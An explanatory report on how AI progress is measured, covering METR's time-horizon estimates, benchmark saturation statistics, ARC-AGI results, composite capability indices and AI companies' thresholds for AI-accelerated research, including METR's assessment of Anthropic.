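The software around the model has had a smaller effect. When METR switched to a different testing system, its estimates on the old tasks fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes for GPT-4o and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both changes were within the margins of error, and the three models METR tested on the new suite got nearly the same results with both systems. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR also tried Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and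 found no difference.

The measured length of a task also depends on whose working time is counted. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample of human testers as very small and biased. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on problems from its own software projects than the people who maintained the code. An AI with a one-hour time horizon can therefore do roughly what a skilled newcomer to a project does in an hour, and an expert on the project might need only a few minutes for the same work.

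METR also ignores the time people spent on failed attempts, because those attempts often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them would raise the models' time horizons by 28–47%.

The growth rate is more reliable than any one model's time horizon. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If everyone in METR's sample took twice as long as they should have, every time horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. Even a threefold error in one model's time horizon is small compared with a 20,000-fold increase in time horizons.

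An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious, because it would change the results for the newest models but not the older ones. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, that would cause another error of this kind, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it.

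### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs are messier because people have to work out what a client wants, coordinate with colleagues and judge whether the result is good enough. Developers also train models heavily on problems that software can grade, so METR's tasks resemble the work that models are trained on most.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Results on tidy tasks may therefore overstate what a model can do, but not how fast it is improving. Even the messiest tasks in the suite were much tidier than a typical job. METR later found that models performed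 substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

METR also ran a trial in 2025 to see how much AI helped experienced programmers. Sixteen developers worked on open-source software they already knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that they took 19% longer with early-2025 AI models.

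This seems to conflict with the time horizons of the period, which were around an hour. The gap between contractors and maintainers explains part of the conflict. A task that takes a maintainer 15 minutes could take a contractor between 75 minutes and four and a half hours, and a model with a one-hour time horizon would probably fail at it. Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in METR's code, where the models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Time horizons also don't include the time a developer who uses AI spends writing instructions, waiting and checking the output.

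The trial is now old, and models have improved enormously since, so its result is not a good estimate of how much AI helps programmers in late 2026. But the gap between tests and real work remains. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the gap using data from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies. He found that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These time horizons were extrapolated from the models' scores on other benchmarks rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Still, the two companies' figures suggest that a time horizon should not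 be read as the length of job an employee can hand over to a model.

Progress may also be slower on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update tried to measure some of this work directly. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers graded. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the tests useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

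## How benchmark saturation removes the measurement

By May 2026 METR could no longer reliably measure the best models, because they could complete nearly all of its tasks. Most benchmarks eventually saturate like this. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart or, more importantly for safety, to put an upper limit on what they can do.

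*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from astronomy to international law. When MMLU came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, and random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results.

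### Why a high score carries little information

Evaluators learn most from a question when the model has about an even chance of getting it right. In the standard one-parameter test model, the probability of a right answer, p, depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much one answer reveals about ability, equals p(1 − p) in this model. A question that an AI gets right half the time provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units, while one it gets right 98% of the time provides 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, about 13 times less. Information adds up across separate questions, so the table also shows how many questions at each success rate would estimate ability as precisely as 100 questions at 50%.

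| Share of questions solved | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 526 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 1,276 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2,525 |

On METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. By this formula, those 82 tasks together provide about as much information as six or seven tasks that the model completes half the time.

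The percentage score makes the problem hard to see because its margin of error shrinks near the ceiling. On a 100-question test, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 5 points at a score of 50% but only 1.4 points at 98%. Yet each point near the ceiling represents a much bigger difference in ability. Going from 50% to 51% improves a model's odds of a right answer by 4%, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1. A perfect score gives no upper estimate of the odds.

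### Wrong answer keys, leaked questions and easy grading

The highest score a model can legitimately reach on a benchmark is often below 100%. Lee notes that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. Suppose two models answer 95% and 99% of the sound questions correctly and score nothing on the faulty ones. Their overall scores would be 88.8% and 92.6%. The first model gets sound questions wrong five times as often as the second, but their scores differ by less than four points.

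Faulty tasks distort a time horizon in a different way, by causing unexpected failures on very short tasks that make METR's curve too shallow. A failure with a one in 1,000 chance under the curve counts about ten times as heavily as one with an even chance. According to an analysis by METR (2026), the distortion is worse because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

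Leaked questions cause the opposite error. If test questions or close copies get into the training data, a model can answer from memory, and its score overstates its ability. Both errors can affect the same benchmark, as OpenAI found when it examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. Many of the tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions, which lowered scores. Scores also increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the code in question.

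Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that software can grade, because human graders are slow and expensive. Naam describes this as a selection bias towards clear-cut work. Developers prefer the same tasks for reinforcement learning, which, according to Newsroom America, has driven the gains in programming and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. Training therefore often improves the most easily tested abilities fastest, and the tests of those abilities saturate first. A model can get a top score on such a test while still doing poorly at related work that is harder to grade.

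### How often benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks. They began with 190 that large developers had used in 61 reports between January 2022 and November 2025, added other widely cited ones, and then dropped any that lacked a clear scoring method or an up-to-date leaderboard. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, authorship and known faults.

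In their definition, a benchmark is saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that anyone can expect. The true ceiling is rarely known, so their index relies on the gap between the best score and the fifth-best:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were above 0.9.

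The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on a hypothetical benchmark with 400 questions, their method treats it as having 20 questions. This gives a standard error of 9.5 points and an index of 0.84, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 400 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points and the index is 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The order is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

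The index also cannot distinguish models that have reached a ceiling from models that are all stuck at 40%. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it.

Age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this difference alone was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

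Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Those written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults such as wrong answers or leaked questions.

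More than two in five young benchmarks had lost most of their power to separate the top models within two years. Even with the uncertainty about the index, that is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by replacing old tests.

### METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. The upper end of the interval was well beyond the longest task, so it came from extending the curve past all the data.

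Five tasks are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 55% on tasks of this kind has a 5% chance of completing all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. If the model fails one task, that lower limit drops to about 34%, and METR could not say with 95% confidence whether the model's 50% time horizon was longer or shorter than these tasks. Repeated attempts help little, because they measure how reliably the model does a particular task and give little information about other tasks of the same length.

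METR would need 14 successes on 14 different tasks to show a true success rate of at least 80%, and 29 out of 29 to show at least 90%.

METR had tried to prevent this problem in January by more than doubling the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. METR reported that this cut the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Twenty-two days later METR added Opus 4.6, for which the upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated".

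Small changes in method also started to matter more. In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistics that had made every model's curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older models, whose results lay in the middle of the suite. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

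Better statistics can help only a little, because no curve can make up for long tasks that METR never gave the models. METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the Opus 4.6 results. The version that gave every model's curve the same slope was best at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit.

METR's interval was 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview and 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the two overlapped almost completely. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But the chart could not show how large the improvement was. Extrapolating from the Opus 4.6 figure using the jump in a composite capability index gives about 87 hours for Mythos Preview, well above METR's upper bound of 55.

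Saturation makes models appear almost equal on MMLU, and a reader might conclude that progress has stopped. On METR's chart, the newest point keeps rising while its confidence interval becomes very wide. The wide interval makes saturation easier to recognise there, provided that readers look at it as well as the point.

### Two ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests contain puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge but that were expected to be hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

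ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive environments whose rules a model has to discover by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, at launch in March, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the foundation verified the 100% result.

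Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as a benchmark that remained unsaturated despite years of exposure. Their data predate the November scores, which show how quickly that can change.

The formula p(1 − p) is symmetrical, so a test gives as little information about ability at a score of 1% as at 99%. In March, evaluators could use ARC-AGI-3 to show that models lacked an ability, but not how far they were from having it. With the adapted setup, the best model had reached the ceiling by November, so the test could have measured that distance for less than eight months.

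Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), which put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore still rank models under equal conditions. It is much less useful for finding out what a model cannot do, because that requires considering the best available elicitation, and with it GPT-6.2 Astra solved everything.

The low scores in March would not have been a good reason to relax either, because a low score on grids or small games cannot rule out an ability to attack computer systems. Less than two months later, Mythos Preview went beyond what METR could reliably measure in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

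### Losing the ability to rule danger out

Developers often use tests to show that a model is not dangerous. They choose tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity and that any dangerous model should be able to do. If the model fails them even with good elicitation, it almost certainly cannot do the dangerous activity. For example, a model that cannot complete an hour-long programming task cannot replace a research engineer.

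Passing the test is not evidence that a model is dangerous, because many harmless models can also finish an hour of programming. Once every new model passes, the test no longer provides evidence of safety.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and that every dangerous model would pass a certain test. At first, only 10% of harmless models pass. A failure rules out danger, and a pass raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 34%, which is a strong reason to investigate. A few years later, 95% of harmless models pass. A failure would still rule out danger, but almost no model fails, and a pass raises the chance only from 5% to 5.2%, so the developer learns practically nothing from the test.

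Anthropic faced this problem with Opus 4.6. The company had used tests to show that earlier models could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level, remote-only researchers, an ability that would have required stronger safeguards. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could do such a job, and they said no. They may well have been right, since they worked with the model every day. But outsiders cannot repeat the survey as they could rerun a test, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

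Some evaluators have concluded that the field is running out of benchmarks that can put an upper limit on what AI can do. Harder tests cost more and take longer to build, and models improve quickly enough to saturate them, sometimes before they are finished. They argue that if progress continues at its early-2026 rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

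One reply is that evaluators could still write harder tests if they spent enough. Another is that they could give models problems nobody has solved, such as open questions in mathematics. These have no answer key to leak, and their difficulty isn't limited to what people can already do. But once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so each problem gives only one fair comparison among the models that exist at the time. And a model's failure on an open math problem shows little about whether it can help someone make a weapon.

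A more basic objection is that the search for an upper limit assumes the limit will be reassuring. If models keep improving, some will eventually have the abilities that companies want to rule out, and then no accurate test could give the desired result. This is correct, but it makes saturation more serious, because evaluators need to distinguish a model that passes because it is dangerous from one that passes because the test is too easy, and both get the same score.

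### Where the comparison with fusion fails

The triple product also stopped being a good measure once the National Ignition Facility (NIF) achieved ignition. But by then the fuel had passed a threshold that physicists had calculated decades earlier, and they already had a better measure, the gain.

AI benchmarks can measure progress only up to the hardest tasks their designers included. METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, roughly the limit of what it could prepare and check. ARC-AGI-3 stops at puzzles that people can solve, because its designers wanted to compare AI with people. Neither limit has a known relation to danger, so a model's score does not indicate whether it might become dangerous well before it reaches the end of the test or long after.

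An equivalent in fusion would be a thermometer that stopped at 2 keV because a longer scale was too expensive to make, when the centre of a NIF capsule has to reach about 4 keV for ignition. A reading below 2 would have ruled out ignition, but once every experiment read "2 or more", researchers could not have told whether they were halfway to ignition or past it. They would still have known they needed a thermometer that went up to at least 4 keV, whereas AI evaluators do not know how far their scale has to extend.

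AI tests can stop measuring progress before the event they are meant to track, when a company has to decide whether to add safeguards. Fusion's triple product has no maximum, and it became a poor guide to progress only after the event it was supposed to measure.

### Longer tasks and estimated difficulty

Adding longer tasks is the most direct remedy, and METR did so again in November 2026. Lee suggests that tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours or more would extend the life of the suite by at least a couple of years. That may be optimistic, because going from 30 to 160 hours covers only about 2.4 doublings of the time horizon. Those doublings would take a little over ten months at the 131-day doubling time METR measured for models since 2023, and about seven months at the 89-day doubling time it measured for models since 2024.

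The tasks are also expensive to time. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to take part. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, and the cost could exceed $1 million for specialists. METR and Epoch AI built a suite of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

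Longer tasks are also harder to keep self-contained. A month of real work involves questions and changes of plan. METR can remove these so that software can grade the result, but the task is then less like real work. If METR leaves them in, two people may disagree about whether the model succeeded.

Evaluators can save money by estimating how long tasks take instead of timing people. METR already does this for most of its longest tasks. The estimates are rough, but ordinary errors in task lengths may matter less than the shortage of tasks. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, and METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. Fifty long tasks with rough estimates might therefore be more useful than five with careful timings.

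Rough estimates are riskier if they are all wrong in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. When METR added about as much random error to the task lengths as it thinks they already contain, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by between 0% and 150%.

Evaluators can also use the models' results to correct how they convert the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian did. This helps with tasks that some models complete and others don't, but it does not extend the scale, because the results give only an upper limit on the difficulty of a task that every model completes and a lower limit on the difficulty of one that none completes.

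### Open-ended tests and data from real use

A test without a maximum score avoids saturation. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

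A model can keep looking for a faster program until it reaches the hardware's limit, so this method can separate models that both pass an ordinary test. But the pilot used a single task, and its result compares one model with another. Anyone using it as a threshold would still have to decide how large a speed-up is dangerous.

Open-ended tasks that need human judges have different weaknesses. METR's November update reported that its researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so that test is far from saturated. But a score of zero doesn't show how close the AI is to succeeding, and judges may change their standards as they see better work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said they needed much more work.

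Companies can also measure how well models do the jobs their own employees give them. These data include messy work that benchmarks leave out, and they can give very different results. For the best models of 1 September 2026, Naam estimates a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate by extrapolating from benchmarks, but only about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data.

Such data do not saturate in the usual way, because employees try harder jobs as the models improve. But this makes the data difficult to compare over time. If users give a much better model much harder work, its success rate may hardly change. METR had a similar problem when it repeated its trial of AI's effect on programmers. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they did not want to work without AI on tasks they expected it to speed up. METR concluded that the true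 speed-up was probably larger than it had measured.

Internal data are also a poor way to rule out misuse. Employees at an AI company do not normally ask a model to help them build a weapon, so its performance on their work is weak evidence of whether it could. And the company can collect the data only after its staff start using the model, which is too late if internal use is itself dangerous.

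## A trigger based on the speed of AI progress

Nobody knows what test score would mean an AI model is dangerous, but a company can tell when its models are improving much faster than they used to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all put thresholds based on the speed of progress in their safety policies. The main concern behind these thresholds is AI that does AI research. If models help to build better models, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

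To measure a change in the speed of AI progress, a company needs a scale that lasts for years, but most benchmarks saturate too soon. A composite capability index lasts longer because it combines the results of many benchmarks.

### How a composite index works

The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI bases on the method of Ho and colleagues. It uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a number for its ability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Together these predict the model's score:

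expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores rise as models get better. Software looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this works even if each model has been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

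The table shows an invented example in which both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2.

| Model | Ability | Old benchmark (difficulty 130) | New benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125 | 27% | Not tested |
| B | 140 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 155 | Not tested | 73% |

Model B connects the two benchmarks because it was tested on both. Its score of 88% on the old benchmark puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 12% on the new one puts it 10 points below, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. Model A is 5 points below the old benchmark and model C is 5 points above the new one, so model C is 30 points ahead of model A, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the calculation needs many more models and benchmarks.

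An index can remain useful after any of its benchmarks saturates. Evaluators add a harder benchmark and use the results of models tested on both to put them on the same scale.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. Comparing the old rate of progress with the new one avoids this problem, because shifting the scale changes neither rate and stretching it multiplies both equally. The comparison is still only valid if a point gained near 160 represents as much progress as a point gained near 120.

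No score on the index marks the start of danger. The index also still needs some benchmarks that the best models have not saturated. If a model got almost everything right on every benchmark in the index, its results might fit an ability of 185 about as well as one of 165.

A single number can also fail to reflect gains in the ability that matters most. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased model that scored only slightly higher than earlier models on the company's index. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

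### The companies' thresholds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared what the three companies' policies require.

| Policy | Speed of progress | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI | Two years' normal progress in one year | Automation plausibly explains much of the increase |
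| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Not stated | Developers have used the model to speed up their work |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3. A model would have to cut the time for such a step to four weeks, which implies that it would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

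Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much training compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as nine times the compute. Two normal years have the same effect as 9 × 9 = 81 times the compute, so a company that achieved this in one year would have doubled its rate of progress. This is much harder than doubling its researchers' productivity.

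Anthropic has since changed the comparison. The policy that took effect in July 2026 compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company can no longer make a doubling easier to reach by including slow early years in its average, but it still has to decide when AI's contribution became significant.

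Google DeepMind's wording contains no number, so an outsider could show that the company's progress had sped up by 50% and still not know whether it had crossed its own threshold.

A threshold on speed can also catch a danger that a threshold on full automation would miss. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR also thought the staff survey behind Anthropic's argument was weak evidence, because the sample was small and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

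### One threshold for all three companies

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that they think all three companies have implicitly accepted. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times faster than the baseline for at least three months.

They chose three months because OpenAI's threshold then requires the same amount of extra progress as Anthropic's. Suppose a company's models normally gain 16 points a year. At twice that speed, which is Anthropic's threshold, they gain 32 points in a year, 16 more than usual. At five times the speed, which is OpenAI's, they gain 20 points in three months instead of the usual 4, also 16 more.

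The two thresholds require the same amount of extra progress but still give different results. A company that doubled its speed and stayed at that speed for ten years would meet Anthropic's condition every year and never meet the common one. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want the common threshold to be a minimum, and any company could keep a stricter one of its own.

To check the threshold, an auditor would take a company's newest frontier model and an earlier one released at least three months before it:

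rate = (new score − earlier score) / time between the releases

The company has crossed the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the period moved forward every year, steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline, and the company might never cross the threshold however fast its progress became.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview cross it?

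Anterola and colleagues tried the method on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, called AECI. They read the scores off a chart, so the figures are approximate. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. Opus 4.6 had scored 152, but Anthropic had released it only 61 days earlier. They therefore went back to Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November 2025, 134 days before Mythos Preview:

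(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

For the baseline, they used the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, well below the threshold of 5. To cross it, Mythos Preview would have had to score 175, about 30 points more than Opus 4.5.

The ratio depends on the baseline and the earlier model. The scores in the paper allow two more baselines, Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. The table shows how they change the result.

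| Baseline period | Points a year | Ratio from Opus 4.5 | Ratio from Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to February 2025 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| March 2024 to November 2025 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| February to November 2025 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |

Only one of the six ratios exceeds 5. It compares Mythos Preview with a model released two months earlier and uses the slowest stretch of 2025 as the baseline, and the proposal allows neither. Even if every score on the chart were misread by one point in the direction that raises the ratio most, the ratio of 2.66 would rise only to about 3.4, still below 5.

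But all six ratios are above 2, so the same figures suggest that progress doubled in speed over a few months. Whether Mythos Preview counts as a warning therefore depends mainly on whose threshold an auditor applies, but also on which models the auditor includes. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the trend from before Mythos Preview, so someone who followed only the Opus models would have seen almost no acceleration.

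Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic uses a different selection from Epoch AI, including some internal tests, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. Anterola and colleagues note that Ho and colleagues found the rate of increase fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, but this needs rechecking whenever a benchmark is added.

The baseline seems reasonable for OpenAI as well. Kaplan's December 2026 article lists o1 at 142.5 and o3 at 149, according to oaoage's summary. At the pace implied by OpenAI's policy, that 6.5-point gain would take 20 weeks, or about 17 points a year. The close match with the baseline may be partly luck, since the two sets of scores might not come from the same version of the index.

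### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though the company also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

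METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR also carried out a longer investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

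METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows the main estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, under other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
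| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make comparisons with other companies' models misleading.

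Unreleased models also affect the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that with only the public models, someone could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out, but outsiders could not have known their scores.

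The assessment is the best public evidence that AI progress has sped up at a leading company, but it is still too imprecise for a threshold of exactly 2. Every range in the table includes 2, and the separate estimate is 1.4. The common threshold would be easier to apply because none of these estimates is close to 5.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what was missing. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so even an unredacted report might not have settled the question.

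### Was AI the cause?

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

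That may be enough for Anthropic's policy, which requires only that automation be a plausible explanation. OpenAI's wording is stricter because it requires the model to cause the improvement.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She also argued that AI must be speeding up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

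Cotra starts from the two sources of progress in Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms. If compute still grows threefold in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach the 81-fold total. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year in this example, so they must make three years' progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). If algorithms normally contribute more than compute, the required speed-up is smaller, and Cotra puts it at about 2.5 to 3 times.

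Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple economic model, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' work and to the square root of computing power for experiments. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress without extra computing power would therefore take nine times as much work from researchers. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

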